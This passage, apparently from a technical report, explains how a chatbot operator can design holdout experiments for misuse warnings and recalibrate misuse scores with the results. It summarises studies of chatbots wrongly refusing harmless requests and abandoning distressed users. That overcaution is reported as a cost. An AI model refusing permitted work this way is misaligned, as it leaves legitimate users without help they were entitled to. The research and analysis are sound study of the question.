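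A similar effect could lead a chatbot operator to underestimate how much friction discourages legitimate use. If a security check on hacking questions also discourages someone from asking about ordinary programming, the operator will miss this if it only looks at hacking questions. The effect could also be useful if friction on one dangerous subject discouraged requests about another. The experiment provides no evidence on that, because none of its participants were trying to do harm.

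### What refusals cost well-meaning users

Research on how people react to refusals mostly measures satisfaction. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. Refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of live data, won 16%. People therefore seem to dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones, though the prompts behind the two kinds of refusal also differ.

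The penalty was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one about something illegal. Users apparently object most when a request looks harmless, which is also when a refusal is most likely to be a false alarm. Pasch left out conversations with more than one exchange, so the analysis can't show whether people who were refused gave up, rephrased the request or tried to trick the model.

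The wording of a refusal also affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play users with good or bad motives and rate a chatbot's responses, which ranged from a flat refusal to full help. Participants liked full help best, followed by partial compliance, in which the chatbot answers in general terms, leaves out the usable details and never says that it is refusing. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

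An operator that wants to deter misuse might still choose to refuse openly. A user who gets a vague answer may not realise that a safeguard caused it, and so may not suspect that anyone noticed the request. Some users will ask again for more detail. A legitimate user who gets the same answer won't know to apply for vetted access.

Participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively when the chatbot refused their harmful requests than participants playing well-meaning users did when it wrongly refused theirs. This could hint that refusals provoke the people they are aimed at, but the participants were paid volunteers acting out a motive. A real attacker's annoyance would also matter only if it led to more harm than the refusal prevented.

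A mistaken refusal can do more than irritate some users. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, cite earlier research in which vulnerable people felt abandoned when a chatbot would not engage with them. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Survey participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effect, which is slightly harmful, and 4.07 for long-term effect, which is close to neutral. Opinions varied widely, and the examples came largely from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so these averages are weak evidence about refusals in general.

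A count of prevented misuse won't include harm to a distressed user who gets no help. An operator that tests a stricter refusal policy should therefore measure what happens to well-meaning users in both the treatment and control groups, including how many stop using the service and whether they find help elsewhere.

### Whether riskier users respond less

The social media trials suggest that heavy offenders still respond to some interventions, but perhaps not in proportion to how much they offend. On Facebook, deletion prevented about as many violations by repeat offenders as by first-time ones. Repeat offenders would probably have committed more violations otherwise, so deletion probably prevented a smaller share of theirs. The Nigerian trial also suggests a smaller proportional reduction among the most hateful users.

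Risk targeting can still be the right choice when an intervention cuts hate posts by a smaller percentage among high-risk users. If the more hateful half of the Nigerian users posted five times as many hate posts as the other half, cutting their hate posts by just 0.64% would have prevented as many posts as the 3.2% cut that the videos produced in the less hateful half. A real effect that small could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a trial of this size. Effect targeting would clearly be better only if the worst offenders hardly responded or responded by offending more, and none of these trials shows that.

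The trials also included few people like the ones who worry chatbot operators most. Someone who insults a stranger on Twitter or clicks on a dubious advertisement has usually put little effort into it and loses nothing by stopping. A criminal group that uses a chatbot to break into companies has money at stake and might well ignore a warning, but none of these trials tested that. An operator would have to include its own high scorers in a trial to find out how they respond.

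## Designing a holdout experiment for a safety intervention

To test how its own high scorers respond to an intervention, an operator has to withhold it from some of them. That is only worth doing if the result could change what the operator does, so the design should start from the decision the result would inform.

To choose between bands A and B in the invented example, the operator needs to know which band's risk falls more after a warning. An average over all users wouldn't show this, though the operator would need it to decide whether to keep the warning at all. Before the trial starts, the operator should write down the decision it faces, what result would change that decision, and which outcome it will count, preferably one that doesn't depend on the classifier.

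### Who enters the trial

Users should enter the trial when they would first get the intervention. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 members in each. The first tested a filter that hid offensive comments. Members entered the trial when they opened a thread containing a comment the filter could hide, and Nextdoor then randomly assigned them to see the comment or not. Including members who never opened such a thread would have added noise and no information about the filter.

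A chatbot operator can run its classifier on every account and record when one in the holdout group would have received a warning. Each account should enter the experiment at its first warning, actual or withheld, because a warning may affect whether the user triggers another.

The operator also has to check that the intervention reached people. Nextdoor's first filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because it could not hide a comment until a member had reported it. None of 11 other measures changed significantly, but the filter may have been too weak to affect them. In the second trial, Nextdoor scored posts as soon as members wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Members still didn't visit, read or write significantly more or less, and they posted as much offensive material as before. The second trial is therefore much stronger evidence that quietly hiding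 content doesn't change behaviour.

### Messages, accounts, people or organisations

The operator can randomize several kinds of unit, and its choice determines which effects it can measure.

| Unit | What the trial can measure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Whether the user drops or rewords that request | The same user gets a warning on some requests and not others, so later behaviour reflects both |
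| Account | Later behaviour on that account | One person may have several accounts |
| Person | Later behaviour on all of the person's known accounts | The operator needs personal data to link accounts, and will miss some links |
| Organisation | Later behaviour of everyone in it | There are far fewer units to compare |

The account is the simplest unit to randomize when a warning is meant to change what people do the following week. This works badly if users respond to the warning by opening new accounts.

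Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 people with one account each, and 100 people in each arm would misuse the chatbot if not warned. In the warned arm, 50 of those 100 keep misusing it on the same account, 20 stop, and 30 move to a second account and ignore any further warning. The operator randomizes new accounts like any other, so 15 of the second accounts end up in the holdout arm.

| What the operator counts | Holdout group | Warned group | Apparent reduction |
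|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that misuse the chatbot | 115 | 65 | 50 |
| People who misuse the chatbot | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Counting accounts instead of people makes the warning look two and a half times as effective as it is. If the operator can link accounts through payment details, phone numbers or verified identities, it can keep each person in one arm and count what they do across all their accounts. Skilled attackers will hide those links, so the remaining error is probably largest among the users with the highest risk scores.

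Linking accounts doesn't help if the 30 people move to another company's chatbot. The operator then sees 100 people misusing its service in the holdout group and 50 in the warned group. From its own data, it can only conclude that the warning reduced misuse across all services by somewhere between 0 and 50 people per 1,000, assuming the warning provoked nobody. To narrow the range, the operator would need information from other companies or from victims.

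Interference can also make an intervention look weaker than it is. If warned users tell colleagues that the operator is watching, some colleagues in the holdout group may become more careful too. The operator can avoid much of this by putting everyone in an organisation in the same arm. It then needs more users, because people in one organisation tend to behave alike, and a tenth user from the same company adds less information than a user from a new one. The usual multiplier is

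1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users in each organisation and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 1.95 times as many users as one that randomizes individuals.

### Users who end up in the wrong arm

Crossover happens when someone in the holdout group gets the intervention anyway. In a chatbot trial, a human reviewer might warn a held-out user, or a different safeguard might catch the user's request.

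*Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Control Group Crossover* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2024) looked for crossover at Georgia State University, where some chemistry students were given a chatbot that texted them reminders and practice quizzes. The researchers randomized individual students in one lecture course and whole laboratory groups in another. Students in the control group could ask for the chatbot if they heard about it, but none of the 170 did, under either method. This mildly supports randomizing individuals, although people probably talk more about a warning that accuses them of misuse than about a study aid.

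Crossover makes an effect look smaller. If a warning reduces harm by 3 percentage points but 20% of the holdout group also get one, the difference between the arms will be about 2.4 points. Dividing 2.4 by 0.8 recovers the 3 points if the warning works equally well for everyone. The operator should still compare the arms as originally assigned, because dropping the held-out users whom reviewers had warned would remove some of the most dangerous people from only one arm.

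Mata and colleagues cite work by Rhoads showing that randomizing individuals can make an effect easier to detect than randomizing whole groups, even with some contamination between individuals and none between groups. In the example, with 20% crossover, the trial needs about 1.56 times as many users (1 / 0.8²), compared with 1.95 times for randomizing organisations. Crossover also makes the estimated effect too small unless the operator corrects for it.

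A permanent holdout group can dilute an effect even for users outside it. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that two users use together and that work only if neither is in the holdout group. If a fifth of users are in that group, everyone else can use the feature with at most about 80% of other users. Most chatbot conversations have only one user, but the same problem could arise in shared workspaces.

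### Drawing lots within score bands

The operator should randomize separately within each score band. With a single draw over all eligible users, a small top band could end up with too few people in the holdout group to detect an effect. The operator can also hold out different shares of each band, such as half of one and a tenth of another, as long as it records each user's probability of being held out and compares users within the same band.

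Once the operator has randomly assigned a user, nobody should change the assignment because the case looks worrying, except under a safety rule set in advance. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, describe the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which was meant to measure how a daily ration of milk affected schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children who seemed to need it most, which may have helped those children but badly damaged the comparison.

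### How many users the trial needs

A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The second figure is the trial's power. If p₀ is the rate of harm without the intervention and p₁ the rate with it, the number of users needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

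The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for a 5% two-sided test and 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary by chance.

In band B, a warning lowers the risk from 40% to 28%:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2016) / 0.12² ≈ 240 users per arm

For a fall from 1% to 0.9%, the result is very different:

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0089) / 0.001² ≈ 148,000 users per arm

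The second trial needs over 600 times as many users because the difference in rates is 120 times smaller, and the formula squares it. Outcomes also vary less when harm is rare, but not by enough to compensate. (The four million users mentioned earlier would measure such an effect as precisely as the student trial did, which takes far more data than detecting it.)

Comparing an intervention's effect between bands usually takes more data than measuring its average effect. If an operator splits its users into two equal bands, each band's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate because it uses half the users. The difference between the bands contains the errors of both estimates, so it has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many users, and detecting one half as large takes about 16 times as many. If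 misuse falls from 1% to 0.9% on average, detecting the smaller difference would take about 2.4 million users per arm. Owen and Varian find that when the effect changes steadily along the score, the estimated change from the middle of the ranking to the top has three times the variance of the estimated average effect in a fully randomized trial.

Large differences take far fewer users to detect. A warning reduces risk by 2 points in band A and by 12 points in band B. The operator could detect that 10-point gap with about 610 users per arm in each band, or roughly 2,400 in all, but would need about 6,500 users per arm to show that the warning has any effect in band A. An operator that only wants to know which band to warn first doesn't need the larger trial.

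### Duration and stopping rules

Follow-up should start when each user enters the trial and last equally long in both arms. A week may be enough to see whether people heed a warning, but not whether the effect lasts. On Twitter, the effect of warnings about suspension had faded within a month. Grüning and Katsaros followed members for 30 days in their first trial and 60 in their second, and some for several months more. In a longer trial, more users will open second accounts or cross over, and the operator may release a new model to which people respond differently.

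The operator should decide in advance when it will look at the results. If it checks five times and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% threshold, its chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises to about 14%. It will also tend to stop when random variation has exaggerated the effect. Statisticians deal with this by planning a few interim checks and requiring much stronger evidence at the early ones.

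A separate safety rule should let someone outside the product team end the trial if serious harm in the holdout group passes a set limit, without waiting for statistical significance. The operator should also restore full safeguards for any held-out user who moves on to something much more dangerous. The operator still counts that user in the holdout group, which makes the measured effect slightly too small, but that is better than letting the user continue.

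### Leaving some dangerous users untreated

The main objection to a holdout experiment is that some people will suffer harm that the intervention would have prevented. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason not to randomize content moderation on Facebook. They add that malicious users could exploit a trial by posting harmful material from unmoderated accounts.

TikTok has faced this criticism since August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential company document. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding users with harmful content, but left 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version. The test lasted up to a year and was meant to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less. The holdout group included a 16-year-old boy whose feed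 showed him videos about suicide and self-harm, and who died by suicide in February 2022. Nobody can know what would have happened if he had been in the other group.

Two US senators asked TikTok why it had put minors in control groups (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. TikTok confirmed that its tests may leave some users with the original version but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Claims Journal, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

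An operator can run a much smaller holdout experiment than TikTok's, which held out about 100 times as many people as each arm would need to detect a fall in harm from 1% to 0.9%. The operator can also exclude children, whom TikTok included, and measure the benefit to users, whereas TikTok measured a cost to the company.

The objection still applies to a small, well-run trial, but not running one can also lead to harm. In the comparison of bands A and B, leaving about 610 users in each band without a warning would lead to roughly 85 more harmful accounts than warning everyone in the trial. If the result persuaded the operator to send its next 10,000 warnings to band B instead of band A, those warnings would prevent 1,000 more harmful accounts. A real operator wouldn't know these numbers beforehand, and might find from the trial that its existing policy was right.

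If an operator can't give the intervention to everyone eligible, a trial might not reduce the number of people treated. An operator with enough staff to review 500 accounts a week can choose them at random from 1,000 eligible accounts and still review 500. The objection that a trial leaves people untreated is stronger for automatic warnings, which the operator could send to everyone.

Shrinking the holdout group's share of the trial helps less than it might seem. The table shows how many users the operator needs to detect band B's fall from 40% to 28%.

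| Share held out | Users in the trial | Users without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480 | 240 |
| 20% | 790 | 160 |
| 10% | 1,430 | 140 |
| 1% | 13,200 | 130 |

The comparison is only as precise as the estimate for the smaller group, so even a very large warned group can't reduce the number of unwarned users needed much below 130. Holding out 10% of users achieves most of that reduction. Holding out 1% instead would leave only slightly fewer people unwarned, and the experiment would need nine times as many users in total.

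### Trials that withhold less

Some safeguards should stay on for everyone. For example, an operator shouldn't turn off a block on instructions for making a toxin for a holdout group, because a single failure could kill many people and no trial result would justify that. Without a holdout group, the operator can't measure how much harm the block prevents, and results from trials on spam or scams may not carry over.

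The operator can randomize an additional safeguard while keeping the existing ones for everyone. For example, all users remain subject to the usual refusals and bans, and a random half also get a warning. This shows what the warning adds to the existing safeguards, which is usually what the operator needs to know to decide whether to introduce it. It doesn't show what the warning would do alone. If refusals already prevent most of the harm, the warning may add little even if it would have worked well without them.

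The operator could also give both arms an intervention, such as a short delay in one arm and a delay plus an explanation of the operator's rules in the other. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation*, propose a field experiment on friction, which makes social media posts harder to share. Their simulations suggest that friction alone may reduce the number of posts without improving their quality, while friction that also teaches users the platform's rules could improve it.

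A trial that compares two versions of an intervention, with no untreated group, can show which version is better but not whether either is better than nothing. If misuse is equally common in both arms, both versions may work or neither may work. The difference between two versions is also likely to be small. Suppose 10% of users would misuse the chatbot without an intervention, 6% with a delay, and 5% with a delay and an explanation. Detecting the difference between the two versions would take about 8,200 users per arm, compared with about 430 to test the better version against no intervention.

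A staggered rollout suits a new intervention that everyone will eventually get. The operator randomizes the order in which accounts receive it, and those still waiting serve as the holdout group. Nextdoor released its first filter in five waves over two months, although it also kept a control group within each wave. By releasing in waves, an operator can also catch a fault before it affects everyone. But once the last group has the intervention, no holdout group remains, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts longer than the last group's wait.

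### Randomizing near the threshold

An operator can avoid randomizing by comparing users who score just above and just below its threshold for intervening, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did to study Facebook's deletions. This adds no risk because nobody's treatment changes, but it provides little evidence about the users with the highest scores.

In Owen and Varian's tie-breaker design, the operator intervenes with everyone who has a high score and nobody who has a low one, and chooses at random among those in between. They had in mind customer rewards and scholarships, where a company or university wants to treat the highest-ranked people but also to learn whether the treatment works.

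They calculated how much the randomized band helps when half of all users get the treatment and its effect changes in a straight line with their rank. If Δ is the share of users in the randomized band, the trial is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as one with a sharp threshold. The cost is the benefit lost by not giving every treatment to the top half, and it grows with Δ². In the table, both quantities are relative to a trial that randomizes everyone.

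| Share of users randomized | Users needed | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (sharp threshold) | 4.0 times as many | 0% |
| A third | 2.5 times as many | 11% |
| Half | 1.7 times as many | 25% |
| Two thirds | 1.3 times as many | 44% |
| Everyone | The same | 100% |

Randomizing the middle half therefore removes most of the disadvantage of a sharp threshold, while giving up a quarter as much of the benefit of targeting as a full trial would. Owen and Varian suggest randomizing the smallest band that gives an acceptable share of the information from a full trial.

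Randomizing warnings allows more harm than targeting high scorers if the treatment helps more as the score rises. If the treatment helps high scorers less, randomizing prevents more harm because it moves some warnings from the top half to the bottom half.

The design always treats the highest scorers, which is its main weakness for an operator that doubts whether they respond. The operator has to estimate their response by extending a line from the middle of the range. In the four bands, the effect rises from D to B and then collapses in A, so a line fitted to the middle would greatly overestimate the effect at the top. The operator can move the randomized band upwards. Owen and Varian consider a case in which only 15% of people can get the treatment. Treating the top tenth and a random half of the next tenth reduces the variance of the estimate of how the effect changes with rank to about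 60% of what a sharp threshold gives, but it still doesn't randomize the top tenth.

Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, give everyone some chance of treatment and some chance of none, with a higher chance of treatment for people at greater risk. If p is a person's probability of treatment, their method chooses the probabilities that minimize the average of

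1/p + 1/(1 − p)

while still reaching enough high-risk people and staying within the budget. The sum is proportional to the uncertainty each person adds to the estimated effect. It is 4 when p is 50%, 11 when p is 90% and 101 when p is 99%, so near-certain treatment is very expensive in information. The resulting probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, low for people at low risk, rising steeply around the point where the budget would run out, and high for people at high risk.

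Wilder and Welle tested the method by simulating treatment effects on real records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing help and 76,052 people released from jail. The method achieved 90% of the best possible result in reaching people who would otherwise have had a bad outcome, and it needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary randomized trial. Comparing people on either side of a threshold took 4 to 10 times as many.

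Unlike the tie-breaker design, this method collects some evidence about the highest scorers, though up to 1.5 times more slowly than for the average person. An operator that cares most about the top band can adjust the probabilities to measure the effect there. The method is unsuitable for catastrophic harms because even the most dangerous user has some chance of going untreated.

### Consent, review and disclosure

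Companies often test their products without asking users. *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on methods for experiments on Reddit, describes two experiments that raise the question of consent. Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study whether emotions spread between users, and researchers posted undisclosed AI-generated comments in the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView without consulting the community.

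Consent is a particular problem in a safety trial. If the operator tells users they are in the holdout group, potential attackers will know they won't be warned, and their behaviour will no longer show what happens without a warning. Asking for volunteers would leave out the people the operator most needs to study. Users' consent would also be insufficient, because the victims of a scam or network intrusion are mostly other people, whom the operator can't ask.

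The ethics board that reviewed the chemistry chatbot waived consent, and students could leave the treatment or ask to join it at any time. That is a weak precedent for a trial in which people in the holdout group may harm others. A board reviewing such a trial would have to weigh the risk to outsiders as well as to users.

Independent review is therefore more important than for an ordinary product test. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for social media companies that lose or settle lawsuits over harm to children. A court would require the company to keep a holdout group that gets no product updates for a period, typically six or twelve months, so that outsiders could see whether the updates as a whole made things better or worse. The company could exempt any change that it would be unethical to withhold. Outside experts would check the company's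 internal results and report to the court using only aggregate figures.

A chatbot operator could adopt much of this voluntarily. Before a trial, reviewers who don't answer to the product team could check that it is no larger or longer than necessary, that it excludes children and people who seem to be in crisis, and that its purpose is to measure harm rather than lost revenue.

The operator can tell all users in advance that it tests its safeguards on random groups, without revealing who is in which group or when a trial is running. It should not lead anyone to believe that a switched-off protection is working, because that person would have no reason to look for help elsewhere or stop using the service. The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026) describes an allegation of this kind in the New York lawsuit, involving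 users who tried to turn on a safety feature. After the trial, the operator can publish the design, the number of people held out and the results, including any serious harm in the holdout group.

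## Recalibrating a misuse score with experimental data

When a holdout trial ends, the operator knows each user's misuse score, whether the user got the warning, and whether the user caused harm. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest using this data to adjust the score, rather than training a new model to predict harm reduction from the trial alone. An operator can usually train a score on far more data than a trial provides, and can use the same score for warnings, delays and bans, with a separate adjustment for each.

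They describe three approaches, which differ in how far the result can depart from the original score:

- monotonic post-processing rescales the score but keeps users in the same order,
- correction post-processing changes the score for groups of users where the trial shows that it is wrong, and
- model-based post-processing uses the score as one input to a model of the intervention's effect.

More freedom generally takes more data.

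The four invented bands show how the results can differ. Suppose the operator puts all 40,000 accounts into a trial, warning a random 5,000 in each band and holding out the other 5,000. Assume the trial's harm rates match the true rates exactly, so that chance doesn't affect the example.

| Band | Harm, holdout group | Harm, warned group | Estimated harm reduction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
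| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 0.8 |
| B | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 0.9 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| D | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 0.2 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The estimated effects of warnings in bands A and B differ by 10 points, about eight times the standard error of that difference, so there is no real doubt that warnings work better in band B. If a method still ranks band A first, the cause is the method's assumptions, not a shortage of data.

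### Rescaling with a straight line

*Calibration of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Leng and Dimmery, 2024) develops the simplest method to correct models that predict treatment effects. In an experiment on Facebook, one such model seemed to rank groups of users correctly but greatly underestimated the effects. Fernández-Loría and colleagues apply the same method to scores that predict only an outcome, such as a misuse score.

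The operator needs the scores, assignments and outcomes of users whose data it did not use to train the score. It then takes four steps:

1. Sort the users by score and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. In each bin, subtract the warned group's harm rate from the holdout group's, and calculate the standard error.
3. Fit the line harm reduction = a + b × average score through the bins, giving more weight to bins with smaller standard errors.
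4. Put each user's score into the equation.

The line fits poorly with too few bins and follows chance variation with too many. Leng and Dimmery choose the number of bins by fitting the line on part of the data and checking it against the rest.

A line fitted to the four bands with equal weights predicts reductions of about 5.6 points for A, 4.9 for B, 4.4 for C and 4.2 for D, so band A still ranks first. Weighting the bands by standard error gives 6.2, 3.4, 1.3 and 0.7, which is no better for choosing whom to warn. Under this weighting, band D gets 81% of the weight because it has the most precise estimate, mainly as a result of hardly anyone in the band causing harm.

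No choice of weights would put band B first, because the line keeps the original order if b is positive and reverses it if b is negative, which puts band D first. The operator can spot the problem by plotting the line against the estimates for each bin, as Leng and Dimmery recommend. Band B's estimate would lie about seven points above the equally weighted line, more than seven times its standard error.

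A line works well when the score ranks accounts correctly by harm reduction and only its scale is wrong. For example, if an intervention lowers every account's log-odds of misuse by the same amount, harm reduction is close to proportional to risk up to a risk of about 10%. An operator whose accounts all fall in that range could use a line to convert scores into good estimates of harm reduction.

Leng and Dimmery also offer a version that pulls a towards 0 and b towards 1 when data are scarce. This makes sense for a model that already predicts effects, but not for a misuse score, because a score of 80% does not mean that a warning would reduce harm by 80 points.

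### Fitting a curve that never falls

A linear fit assumes that harm reduction changes at a constant rate as the score rises. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) requires only that harm reduction never falls as the score rises.

Ordinary curve-fitting needs a value for each user, but nobody can observe one user's harm reduction. The solution is to give each user a pseudo-outcome, a number that is meaningless for that user but whose average across users estimates the average harm reduction. When half the users get a warning, the pseudo-outcome is +2 for a held-out user who causes harm, −2 for a warned user who causes harm, and 0 for everyone else. In band B, which has 10,000 users, 2,000 held-out users and 1,400 warned users cause harm. The pseudo-outcomes add up to 4,000 − 2,800 = 1,200, and dividing by 10,000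 gives 0.12, a harm reduction of 12 percentage points.

Van der Laan and colleagues use a less noisy version. Let m₀ and m₁ be a model's predictions of a user's risk without and with a warning, and let p be the probability of being warned. The pseudo-outcome is

- m₀ − m₁ + (Y − m₀) / (1 − p) for a held-out user, and
- m₀ − m₁ − (Y − m₁) / p for a warned user.

Good predictions reduce the chance variation in the last term, but the average is correct even with bad predictions, as long as p is correct.

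The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trial data in two and use one part to build the model that predicts m₀ and m₁.
2. Calculate a pseudo-outcome for each user in the other part.
3. Among all curves that stay level or rise as the score rises, find the one with the smallest average squared distance from the pseudo-outcomes.
4. Read each user's predicted harm reduction off the curve.

The resulting estimates rise in steps with the score. Wherever the average effect falls as the score rises, the procedure merges the neighbouring users into one step and gives them their joint average. In the four bands, the effect rises from 0.1 points in band D to 5 in C and 12 in B, then drops to 2 in A. The procedure therefore merges A and B into one step at 7 points.

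An operator with 10,000 warnings can't choose between the two bands on this basis. If it picks at random among their 20,000 accounts, it will prevent about 700 harmful accounts, compared with 1,200 if it warned only band B. If it breaks the tie with the original score, it will warn band A and prevent only 200.

Even so, 7 points is the correct average for the two bands together. Statisticians say that predictions are calibrated when users who get the same prediction really do have that average effect. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the average squared error of any set of predictions splits into two parts:

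squared error = calibration error + distortion

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each prediction and the true average effect for the users who share it. Distortion is the variation in true effects among users who share a prediction. The staircase has no calibration error here, but its distortion is 12.5 squared points. The equally weighted line gives each band its own prediction, so it has no distortion, but its calibration error is about 20. Predicting the overall average, 4.8 points, for everyone would also give perfect calibration, but it would be useless for choosing whom to warn.

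In a randomized trial the operator knows p, so the staircase's calibration error is guaranteed to shrink as the data grow, even if the risk predictions are poor and the true effect doesn't rise with the score. The error falls roughly with the two-thirds power of the sample size, so having eight times as many users cuts it to about a quarter.

Splitting the data wastes some of it. Van der Laan and colleagues propose an alternative called cross-calibration, which divides the data into several parts and makes the predictions for each part with models trained on the others. Every user then contributes to the final curve. In their simulations, cross-calibration did substantially better than setting aside a separate calibration set.

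### Using any calibration method

*Orthogonal Causal Calibration* (Whitehouse, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows that pseudo-outcomes work with many calibration methods besides the staircase. The operator uses one half of the data to estimate the quantities needed for the pseudo-outcomes, calculates the pseudo-outcomes on the other half, and then runs an ordinary calibration method as if they were observed outcomes.

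One such method is histogram binning, which assigns each user the average measured effect for their bin. With the four bands as bins, these averages are 2, 12, 5 and 0.1, so band B ranks first and band C second. The method can reorder the bands because it doesn't assume any relationship between them.

That freedom is risky in a small trial. With 250 warned and 250 held-out users in each band, the standard errors would be about 4.5 times as large. The trial would then rank band A above band C about one time in four, and above band B about one time in 28. Binning also treats everyone in a band alike, so it can't be used to find the responsive users within band A.

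Whitehouse and colleagues prove that the final calibration error, measured on an unsquared scale, is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from errors in the quantities used to construct the pseudo-outcomes, and the second is the error the calibration method would make if those quantities were correct. For an ordinary treatment effect, the first term depends on the error in the assignment probabilities multiplied by the error in the risk predictions, so it disappears in a trial with known probabilities. With ordinary records, the operator would have to estimate both the probabilities and the risks, and at least one of those estimates would need to be accurate.

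Their method also covers trials with crossover and trials in which some users never open the warning. In these trials, the operator can calibrate the effect on users who would see a warning if assigned to one but not otherwise. This requires that assigning someone to a warning never makes them less likely to see it.

Whitehouse and colleagues also prove that calibration won't make the estimates much less accurate. This doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the four bands, the staircase's estimates are closer to the truth than the line's, but an operator that breaks ties with the original score will warn the same accounts either way.

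### Correcting the score for particular groups

All the methods so far use only the score. If verified professionals and anonymous new accounts both score 40%, they get the same prediction, even if warnings affect only the new accounts. Correction post-processing uses the users' other features to find such cases:

corrected score = original score − correction

The correction depends on the user's features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues learn it with decision trees, which divide users into groups by one feature at a time. They have a separate algorithm for each of three possible uses of the score: estimating the size of the effect, classifying it as above or below a threshold, and ranking users by it.

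To correct the sizes of the predicted effects, the operator first linearly rescales the score into the same units as the effect. The algorithm compares each group's average prediction with the effect the trial measured in that group. If the average prediction for verified users is 5 points and the measured effect is 1, it subtracts 4 points from every verified user's prediction. It divides users into the groups that produce the largest squared corrections, then looks for further divisions within each group. If the operator also lets it divide users by the score itself, it can lower band A's prediction by 3.6 points and raise band B's by 7.1, which puts the two bands in the right order. But small groups often show large differences by chance, and the algorithm will treat those as errors to correct.

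For decisions about a threshold, the algorithm leaves the scores alone and gives each group its own cutoff:

1. Take a possible cutoff and consider the rule of warning everyone above it.
2. Find the users whose random assignment happened to match that rule.
3. Use their outcomes, weighted by the probability of their assignment, to estimate the rule's benefit after the cost of the warnings.
4. Repeat for every possible cutoff and keep the best one.
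5. Divide the users where separate cutoffs would bring the largest gain.

Suppose warnings are worth sending only if they prevent at least six harmful accounts per hundred sent. Only band B qualifies, but no single cutoff can include B without A. With the best single cutoff, the operator warns both bands. Those 20,000 warnings prevent 1,400 harmful accounts and need to prevent 1,200 to be worth sending, so the net benefit is 200. With separate cutoffs for scores above and below 60%, the operator can warn band B alone, for a net benefit of 600.

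To improve the order, the algorithm moves groups of users up or down the ranking. It splits users by a feature, adds the same amount to the score of everyone on one side of the split, and estimates how much harm targeting by the new ranking would prevent, averaged over all possible budgets. It keeps the best shift and then looks for another.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues limited their search to ten shifts and to splits with at least 40% of the sample on each side, mainly to save computing time. With the 40% minimum, the algorithm could never separate band A, which contains a quarter of the accounts, from the rest. An operator mainly worried about a small group of very high scorers would have to allow much smaller groups and accept more chance error.

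### Using the score as an input to an effect model

The most flexible approach is to give the score, along with the user's other features, to a model that estimates treatment effects, such as a causal forest. With enough data, the model can learn any relation between score and effect, including one that rises and falls. The score also summarises a lot of information that the model would otherwise have to extract from the trial.

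Athey and colleagues got good results with much less freedom in the student aid trial, using the constant shift in log-odds described earlier. For misuse, their model would be

log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of baseline risk − d × W

where W is 1 for warned users and 0 for held-out ones. The operator would use it as follows:

1. Estimate each user's baseline risk and convert it to log-odds.
2. Fit a, b and d to the outcomes of both groups.
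3. Predict each user's risk with W = 0 and with W = 1, and subtract.
4. Rank the users by the difference.

If the operator trusts the score as a measure of baseline risk, they can set a to 0 and b to 1 and estimate only d. The value of d that best fits the four bands is about 0.39. With that value, the model predicts that a warning reduces harm by 8.9 points in band B, 6.9 in band A and 3.0 in band C. It correctly ranks B first, because a constant shift has its largest effect near 50% risk, but it wrongly ranks A above C.

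*Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk* (Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested a version with one more parameter, which lets the shift grow or shrink steadily with the log-odds of baseline risk. In the four bands, this is enough to recover the true order. The table shows how many harmful accounts the operator would prevent by following each method.

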